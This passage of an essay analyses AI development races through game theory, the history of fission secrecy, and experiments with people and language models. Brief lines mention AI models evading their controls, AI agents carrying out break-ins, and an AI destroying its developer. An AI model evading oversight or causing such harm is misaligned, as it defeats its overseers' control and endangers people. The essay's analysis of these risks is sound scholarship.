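Developers may also fear a rival's AI more than their own. Suppose developer A expects damage of *a* if only A races, *b* if only developer B races, and the average of the two if both race, since each is then equally likely to finish first. Racing still brings a gain of 1.

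If B races, A gets −*b* by holding back and 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2 by racing too, so racing is better by 1 + (*b* − *a*)/2. If B holds back, A gains 1 − *a* by racing. In the next table, A considers B's AI three times as dangerous as its own.

| *a* | *b* | A's gain from racing if B restrains | A's gain from racing if B races | A's trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | None; A always races |
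| 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 9 | −2 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 18 | −5 | 7 | 58% |

Each time the danger doubles, A has more reason to hold back if B does and more reason to race if B races. The trust threshold is

(2 + *b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

which falls as the danger grows, but never below (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *a*). That limit is one half if *b* is three times *a*, and 80 percent if it is nine times *a*. In the original two-developer game, a great enough danger makes restraint best whatever the rival does, as long as *k* is above 0. Here no danger is great enough, because a developer that distrusts its rival's AI and expects the rival to race will always race too.

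News that doubles both dangers makes A more determined to race if it already expects a race, but it doesn't turn a restrained developer into a racer. News about B alone can do that. Suppose A puts both *a* and *b* at 1.5 and is 75 percent sure that B will hold back. A holds back too, because it needs to be only two thirds sure. If an accident at B then raises A's estimate of *b* to 4.5, A needs to be 83 percent sure, so it races.

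### Hurrying to finish before the rules

Evidence of danger may speed up a race by leading developers to expect a pause. Suppose a project is worth 3 to a developer that rushes it and 2 to one that takes its time, so the gain from racing is 1. If there is a 25 percent chance that a pause will block the slower project, the expected value of waiting falls to 1.5 and the gain from racing rises to 1.5. If the expected damage is 1.2, the ratio of damage to gain, *r*, falls from 1.2 to 0.8. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

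Developers have this reason to hurry only if they expect to keep whatever they finish in time. They would gain much less by hurrying if a pause began on the day governments announced it, or if the rules also covered existing models. Expected rules might instead slow developers down, since a model that the government may soon ban is a poor investment. Companies can also oppose the rules instead of rushing to finish before they take effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as limits on using copyrighted material, would damage America's prospects in the race against China.

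### Provocation

The fourth cause requires no new information about the technology. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an outsider to their earlier model of two countries that each know only their own cost of arming. The outsider knows one country's cost and can only make a public statement.

To apply this to developers, suppose each of two developers faces a penalty for racing of between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A developer that races alone also gains 20, and one that holds back while the other races loses 60. Without an outsider, each races if its penalty is below about 33, and there is a 44 percent chance that both hold back.

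Now suppose a hawkish official in A's country knows A's cost. Everyone knows that he wants A to race and B to hold back. In the equilibrium where people listen to him, he makes a provocative statement only when A's cost is between about 34 and 44. In that range, A would hold back without the statement but could be frightened into racing. B hears the statement, expects A to race, and races too unless its own cost is above 60. A expects this response, so it races.

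B also becomes more likely to race when the official says nothing. B can then infer that A isn't one of these waverers, who would have held back, so A is more likely to be a committed racer. As a result, B races 35 percent of the time instead of 33. Overall, the chance that both hold back falls to 36 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides, however hawkish, would be better off without the provocateur.

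It is also an equilibrium for both sides to ignore the hawk, though it may not be if leaders lose popularity by failing to respond. An outsider known to favour restraint has no influence in this game, because he would make the same calming statement whatever A was like, and B would learn nothing from it. So it may be harder for campaigners for a pause to calm two frightened rivals than for a hawk to provoke them.

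Baliga and Sjöström's examples come from older conflicts, such as Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped start a Palestinian uprising. The research they cite on that conflict only partly supports mutual fear as an explanation. Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, but Israeli violence did not lead to more Palestinian violence and may have deterred it.

Danger can also give a country more to gain from making threats. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) find that players in a bargaining model become more hawkish when conflict would be more harmful to them, because they then expect to gain more from challenging an opponent. By the same logic, a country might threaten to race unless its rival made concessions, and evidence of danger could make the rival more willing to give in.

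### How to tell the causes apart

A race that speeds up after a warning could have any of these causes, or none of them. They should leave different traces:

| Cause | What should follow a public warning | What should slow the race again |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is a sign of power | Newcomers enter, even without a rival to fear, and money goes into the ability that alarmed people | Evidence that nobody can control or profit from that ability |
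| Developers trust themselves more | Developers race hardest against the rivals they consider most careless | Proof that those rivals have stopped |
| Developers expect rules | A burst of work that ends when the rules take effect | Rules that also cover work finished early |
| Provocation | Both sides harden, even if nobody has learned anything about the technology | Believable promises of restraint from both sides |

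### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium atoms with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls that he wanted laboratories in America, Britain and France to keep any such result from the Germans. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He thought the chance of a chain reaction was only about 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

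*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how close Szilard came to getting physicists to agree to withhold their papers. By early April, groups in New York and Washington were holding back papers, leading British physicists had promised their support, and Niels Bohr had agreed to go along despite his doubts. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everybody would keep to such an unusual pact, and they might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power if they didn't publish first. They also thought the secret was getting out anyway, because a news release had wrongly suggested that an American group had beaten them to a key result.

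On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

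Harteck and Groth saw the danger as a source of power. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, they wrote in their letter that the first country to use the discovery would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others". They wrote the letter two days after the French paper appeared, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Joos wrote after hearing a colleague's talk on the subject.

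The letters did not start a rush. Harteck got no answer until August. In October an American government committee promised $6,000 for graphite, and Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, calls it "common knowledge", in the everyday sense, that a bomb had come closer, but finds that few people thought hard about what this meant. So the danger was widely known, but for about a year it led to neither restraint nor an all-out race.

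Fear of a rival may have mattered more once governments took the subject seriously. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg later said that the Nazi government had become interested in nuclear physics because it was worried about an American bomb. This is one participant's account, but Szilard similarly feared a German bomb.

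Fission is also a favourable case for the idea that danger attracts racers, because a bomb mainly endangers the enemy. Evidence of its destructive power made it more worth building, while adding much less to the risk the builder expected to face. An AI that might destroy its own developer should be less tempting to build.

### Did fear of AI start AI companies?

Some founders of AI companies have said they started building AI because it frightened them. In 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also reports that two of OpenAI's other founders said Musk worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". This closely resembles the example of a developer that trusts itself more, because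 Altman expected others to build AI whatever he did and thought Google was the wrong company to get there first.

Musk told a similar story in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had wanted a nonprofit counterpoint to Google because its co-founder Larry Page didn't care enough about safety. OpenAI's lawyer disputed this, saying Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he couldn't get total control (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). The judge pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*, 2026).

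The 2015 email is better evidence than the testimony because Altman wrote it long before the lawsuit. But he was trying to interest Musk in a joint project and may have chosen arguments he thought Musk would like. It is also hard to rule out the prize as a motive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, so a founder who cared only about power would have had just as much reason to start early.

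Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman were racing each other because both thought AI could wipe out humanity. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk now says founding OpenAI sped up the race he had hoped to slow, and that Anthropic's later split from OpenAI did too. He may be right, but nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI and Anthropic.

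OpenAI's founders were responding to worries they shared in private, which shows that fear can create a new competitor without any public warning. A public warning could have the same effect on more people at once. It could also help to reveal founders' motives, because those who race only out of distrust of a rival should be willing to stop if the rival verifiably stops, as Hassabis and Amodei have suggested they would, while those who want the rewards of winning should find a reason to continue.

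### Mythos and the US refusal to slow down

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model attracted a lot of publicity for its cyber abilities. A company that released a model with similar abilities a few weeks later must have been working on it already, so its release is not evidence that it was reacting to Mythos. Better evidence would be a company changing its budget or bringing forward a training run after April and giving Mythos as the reason. Governments' motives are easier to tell apart. A government that wanted access to the model to repair its own systems was responding to the danger, while one that started to build a similar model for attacks was responding to the power.

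In September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the US government refused to slow AI development, but this policy predated the break-ins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. In 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The evidence of danger therefore probably didn't cause the refusal, although it didn't prevent it either, and refusing to slow down is different from speeding up.

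The policy does fit the self-trust example on a national scale. Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. If American officials think a Chinese AGI would be nine times as bad as an American one, holding back makes sense to them only if they are more than 80 percent sure that China will hold back too, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

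### Silence can feed a race too

Rivals that hear nothing may assume the worst. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it more closely. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin about fission after noticing that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned it. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in Physics Today, says that Flerov drew the right conclusion from this silence.

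But Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American bomb projects soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear science to those reports. The silence alerted Flerov, but there is little reason to think it started the Soviet programme.

Secrecy about a specific result seems to have slowed Germany down. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists later measured the absorption themselves, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Physicists everywhere already knew that fission might be dangerous, but the Germans lacked a technical result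 that would have helped them build a reactor.

### Publishing the danger without the recipe

The physicists found a way to withhold such steps without giving up credit for them. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee. The committee allowed harmless papers to be published and circulated sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates. His plan covered all American fission research within weeks, without government help. By then, however, the German army was defeating France, and scientists who would have refused six months earlier agreed to take part.

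An AI evaluator could do something similar by reporting how often a model evaded its controls and how much harm that could cause, while keeping the method private. But Breit's committee shared results only among people on the same side. Chinese and American developers would need an evaluator they both trusted, or each might suspect that the other was seeing the withheld details.

It also matters who announces the danger. A company that describes its own model's frightening abilities is also telling investors and rivals how good the model is. An outside evaluator has less reason to boast, and can emphasise failures of control over abilities. A developer well ahead of its rivals also has a reason not to boast, if Bostrom is right that a leader may keep its lead longest by advancing as slowly as it safely can.

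If distrust of a rival is the problem, the most useful evidence would be about flaws that both developers share. In the earlier example, A put the danger from its own AI at 3 and from B's at 9, so it had to be 67 percent sure that B would hold back. If an evaluator showed A that its own AI was just as dangerous as B's, A would need to be only 11 percent sure. A warning about B's AI alone would leave A as confident in its own AI as before.

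More information can sometimes remedy the harm a disclosure causes. A government that learns only that a rival's model can attack power stations may start building its own. If it also learned that the rival couldn't control the model, it might be less eager to build one. Bostrom points out that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so a leading AI company shouldn't be the only judge of which findings are too dangerous to publish.

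## Do people in experiments behave as the theory says?

In experiments, people cooperate more often when they have common knowledge of what they stand to gain, as the theory predicts. But they also cooperate in cases where it predicts they won't, probably because few people reason through a long chain of doubts about each other. Most of the evidence comes from students and online volunteers playing for small sums. The experiments most like an AI race did not vary who knew of the danger.

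### The messenger and the loudspeaker

In 2014 Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker had pairs of people play a stag hunt, presented as an online market game in which one player was a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to sell hot dogs in buns together for a larger profit, which they got only if the partner tried too.

Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an experiment in which players learned in one of four ways that working together would pay more. With private knowledge, a player heard the news but didn't know what the partner had heard. At the second level, the player also knew that the partner knew. At the third, he knew that the partner knew that he knew. For common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

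About 15 percent of players tried to cooperate when their knowledge was private, about 50 percent when it was shared, and 85 percent after the loudspeaker announcement. If partners chose independently, a pair would have succeeded about 2, 25 and 72 percent of the time in those three cases.

Suppose that *k* is 1/2 and that AI developer B is as likely to hold back as these players were to cooperate. The next table shows how large the expected damage *r* must be before developer A should hold back.

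| What players knew | Share who tried to cooperate | Smallest *r* at which A should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | 15% | 1.74 |
| Shared knowledge | 50% | 1.33 |
| Common knowledge | 85% | 1.08 |

At *r* = 1.2, A should hold back only if B behaves like the players who heard the loudspeaker.

Common knowledge might change real developers' behavior less than it changed the players'. A baker with private knowledge had no reason to think the butcher had heard anything, but a developer whose rival runs similar tests can guess that the rival has seen something alarming too. The loudspeaker also announced that working together would pay, which players may have taken as a suggestion to do it. A warning about AI may not suggest restraint so directly.

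De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked what people think others know after a public event. In their first study, 60 people read stories in which two characters, Edward and Sally, both learned of something, such as a car crash, and rated how certain Edward was of various thoughts. When the two had watched the crash together, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for the thought that it had happened, and still 73 for a thought with six layers of who knew what about whom.

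Participants then judged a sentence with 18 such layers, which nobody could follow. After a public event, 63 percent agreed that Edward had reason to believe it. In a second study, which used cartoons, 90 percent agreed when the characters had seen each other watching, compared with 18 percent when each had watched from a hidden spot.

So people seem to treat a public event as a source of common knowledge, whether or not Lederman is right that nobody strictly has it. They also see common knowledge where it doesn't exist. In the second study, participants gave ratings of 30 to 36 to layered beliefs that the hidden witnesses had no grounds for. If A and B both made this mistake about a private test result, each might wrongly assume that the other shared its alarm, and both might hold back. If only A made the mistake, A would hold back alone. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured judgements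 about characters in stories, so their results don't directly show how people would choose in a game.

### Do private signals prevent cooperation?

The theory of global games predicts that small errors in people's private information lead them to give up a better but riskier outcome. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) tested this in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15.

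For each decision, a computer drew a number *Y* between 10 and 90. Option A paid a fixed sum of 20 or 50. Option B paid *Y* if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise, so it resembles restraint in a stag hunt. Option B needed fewer players when *Y* was higher. In the harder version, it needed ten of the 15 players at *Y* = 40 and five at *Y* = 60.

Everyone saw *Y* in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 of *Y*. When everyone sees *Y*, the theory predicts two equilibria over a wide range of *Y*, one where all choose A and one where all choose B. When students see only private numbers, it predicts a single equilibrium, in which each student chooses B if their number is above a certain threshold. A lower threshold means the group gets the better outcome more often.

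| Fixed sum from A | Players B needs at *Y* = 50 | Predicted threshold, private numbers | Observed threshold, private numbers | Observed threshold, everyone sees *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| 20 | 8 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 | 61 | 53 | 52 |
| 50 | 8 | 66 | 55 | 53 |

In three of the four rows, students with private numbers took the risk sooner than theory predicts. In the last row, the ideal threshold would have been 50, and they closed about 70 percent of the gap between the predicted threshold and the ideal. (The rows where B needs five players come from only two sessions per condition.)

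Public information lowered the thresholds further, but only by about 2.5 points on average. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also reports only small differences between the two conditions. The theory did better at predicting the direction of change. Students became more cautious when the fixed sum was larger and when B needed more players.

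Heinemann and colleagues also checked whether public information made behaviour harder to predict, as it might if groups could settle on either equilibrium, and found that it didn't. When everyone saw *Y*, a clear line separated the values at which B failed from those at which it succeeded in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 when the numbers were private. No group that saw *Y* settled near the most cautious threshold.

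The earlier worry was that announcing a danger of *r* = 1.5 could bring back mutual racing as an equilibrium. The students' choices give little reason to expect that, but they had no history of failing to cooperate, and history affected how people chose. Groups that began with a fixed sum of 50 learned to choose B almost as soon as it could pay. When the fixed sum fell to 20, their thresholds were about 5 points lower than those of groups that had started with 20. Early success may have made them trust each other more, and AI developers have had no such early success.

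The students were probably bold partly because they didn't think far enough ahead to be frightened. Heinemann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people failed to reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the earlier example, a developer that read *r* = 1.20 needed eleven steps to reach a reading of 0.98, at which its rival would certainly race. Three steps would have taken it only to 1.14, where the game is still a stag hunt.

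According to Heinemann and colleagues, an experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter also found no significant difference between public and private information, but because both groups ended up playing it safe. In that game, the choice with the best worst-case payoff was also the one the theory predicted under private information. Public information could have led to the better outcome, but it didn't.

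The number of players may also matter. In earlier coordination experiments by John Van Huyck and colleagues, pairs reached the best outcome even when conditions were unfavourable. Groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had coordinated successfully in other versions of the game. Fifteen leading developers might therefore find it much harder than two to agree on a pause.

### When the players differ

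AI developers aren't identical, and when players differ, the simple rule of giving even odds to what others will do may lead to a different choice from the full theory. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) compared the two in games between unequal players and found that the simple rule predicted individual choices better.

Suppose *k* is 1/2 and *r* is 1.2 for developer A and 1.8 for developer B, so B has more to lose from the danger relative to what it gains. To predict which equilibrium two players will choose, global-game theory multiplies what each would lose by being the only one to leave it, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. A would lose 0.2 by abandoning mutual restraint and B would lose 0.8, for a product of 0.16. A would lose 0.4 by leaving a mutual race and B would lose 0.1, for a product of 0.04. The theory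 therefore predicts that both hold back.

If each developer thinks the other is as likely to hold back as to race, A races because its *r* is below 4/3, while B holds back because its *r* is above 4/3. B then gets its worst outcome. It would probably not hold back alone for long, so both could end up racing, even though the theory predicts that they will hold back.

### Do people overreact to public signals?

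In Morris and Shin's beauty contest, a poor public signal does harm because everyone gives it too much weight. Cornand and Heinemann (2014) measured how much weight people give to public and private signals in games of this kind. Their clearest case was a game in which players gained only by matching each other. The equilibrium strategy was to ignore private signals, but players kept using them and so failed to coordinate fully.

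Cornand and Heinemann attribute part of the gap between behaviour and equilibrium to limited reasoning. Limited reasoning can prevent the harm from public information in the earlier example, where developers put a weight of 3/4 on matching each other and the public signal was only one eighth as precise as each private one. Suppose a developer that reasons one step chooses its best estimate of the right level of caution, a developer that reasons two steps responds to others that reason one step, and so on.

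| Steps of reasoning | Weight on the public signal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 0.89 |
| Two | 19% | 0.94 |
| Three | 23% | 1.03 |
| No limit (equilibrium) | 33% | 1.33 |

Without a public signal, the expected loss is 1, so the poor signal helps developers who reason one or two steps and barely hurts those who reason three. In their own analysis, Cornand and Heinemann find that for people who reason two steps, a more precise public signal always raises expected welfare, while a more precise private signal may lower it if coordination is good for society. This reverses the usual advice, which is to worry about public information.

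So a rough public report on AI safety is less likely to mislead ordinary readers than the equilibrium model predicts. It might have more influence on companies that employ specialists to work out how their rivals will react.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers may know of a shared danger without knowing how much restraint would prevent it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in experiments published in 2012 and 2014, in which groups had to make sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain about the threshold, meaning how much they had to sacrifice, but uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect.

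An example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose ten developers can each give up as much as 10 units of profit by slowing down. If they give up less than 50 in total, each loses 20.

If nine developers give up 5 each, the tenth can avoid a loss of 20 by giving up 5, so it does. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the average is still 20 and the tenth developer still gives up 5. But if it expects the others to give up nothing, it gives up nothing too. The developers therefore face a coordination problem, which common knowledge could help them solve.

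Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Each unit a developer gives up lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to that developer and 2 to the whole group. But the developer loses 1 by giving it up, so nobody gives up anything, the catastrophe is almost certain, and each developer loses 20. If all had slowed down fully, each would have lost only 10. Uncertainty about the required total turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone knows that everyone knows of the danger.

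Restraint becomes possible again if the developers can narrow the range of possible required totals. If they know the required total is between 45 and 55, each unit given up within that range lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the developer that gives it up. In this example, any range narrower than 20 units is enough.

Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, whether it is the level of capability beyond which control fails or the amount of safety research needed first. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreement depends on firms seeing this threshold move and matching its speed. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that the agreement would be fragile if each firm could only guess where the threshold was. Evidence about which capabilities are dangerous might then encourage restraint more than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would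 be.

The size of the loss can still matter if it is large enough. In the example, a loss above 100 would make each unit worth giving up even with the widest range. A developer that expected to lose everything in a catastrophe might be in that position. No experiment can put students in that position, because they can lose only the money the experimenter has offered them.

### People and language models in an AI race

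Two experiments from 2026 used a game that its designers describe as an AI race. In the first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player further ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything to a setback. The setback was more likely the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

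Raising that maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, made no detectable difference either. People often played unsafe even at 90 percent, although two players who always did so could expect only about 7 each, far less than if both had always played safe.

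The rival's previous move was a better predictor of unsafe play. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This supports the idea that each side races because it sees the other racing.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the leader had just played unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead slightly raised those odds. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

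The danger in this game also differs from the shared catastrophe in the two-developer game. Only a player who wins or ties for first can suffer a setback, and only because of that player's own choices. A player who answers unsafe play with unsafe play is therefore responding to the competition, not to damage the rival might cause.

In the second experiment, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and versions of it with three to five companies. They first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well but be poor at tracking the state of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for their answers, could change their later choices even though the rules were the same.

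The seven models tested had no strategy in common. Models that played unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to the rival's moves or to falling behind. Unsafe play did not simply rise or fall as companies joined the race. Adding companies also changed the payoffs. Two companies that both play safe earn 1 each per round, while five that all play safe lose 0.2 each. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the lower payoff for playing safe as well as from the number of rivals.

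Pham and colleagues don't treat their models as substitutes for human participants, and their results support that choice. A simulated race between language models may be better evidence of how the prompt's wording affects the models than of how companies behave.

Neither experiment varied whether the danger was common knowledge. The first varied only how large the risk could become. In the second, all the models saw the same state of the race before they chose. So neither can show whether a public warning would have led players to hold back when private warnings did not.

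An experiment to test this could borrow from *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009), in which successive generations of players played a coordination game and each generation left advice for the next. The researchers compared advice that was private, almost common knowledge, and fully common knowledge. An AI race experiment could deliver a warning in the same three ways. It would also need a danger to both players that one player's choices could cause.

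### From students to companies and states

Experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often something will happen outside the laboratory. Thomas and his colleagues changed only what players knew, so the rise from 15 to 85 percent is good evidence that common knowledge can help people cooperate. The result doesn't show that 85 percent of companies would hold back after a public warning.

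Small stakes may have made the players bolder. The students in Frankfurt earned about 17 to 22 euros on average, and one who took a risk at the wrong moment lost very little. By contrast, a company that held back alone could lose its market, and a state might fear for its security. But no student had to worry about a catastrophe, and that worry could make real decision-makers much more cautious.

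Companies and states can also hire people to think about what their rivals are thinking. More careful reasoning isn't always an advantage. Students may have cooperated because they stopped reasoning after a few steps, while a well-advised company might reason to the end and race. But advisers who knew the experimental results might also tell the company that its rival was unlikely to reason that far.

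The experiments removed many of the disagreements that divide real rivals. Players believed what the experimenter told them about the payoffs, and everyone in a pair or group played under the same rules. AI developers disagree about the danger and have only a rough idea of what their rivals want. Because these obstacles are absent in the laboratory, failure to cooperate there is stronger evidence about how developers would behave than success is.

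Most players also got to practise. Heinemann and colleagues told students after each round how many others had chosen B and whether it had worked. In the first round, about 11 of the 15 students in an average group followed a sensible threshold, and by the second about 13 did. Developers can learn from each other's smaller decisions in this way, but not from a catastrophe that leaves them no further decisions to make.
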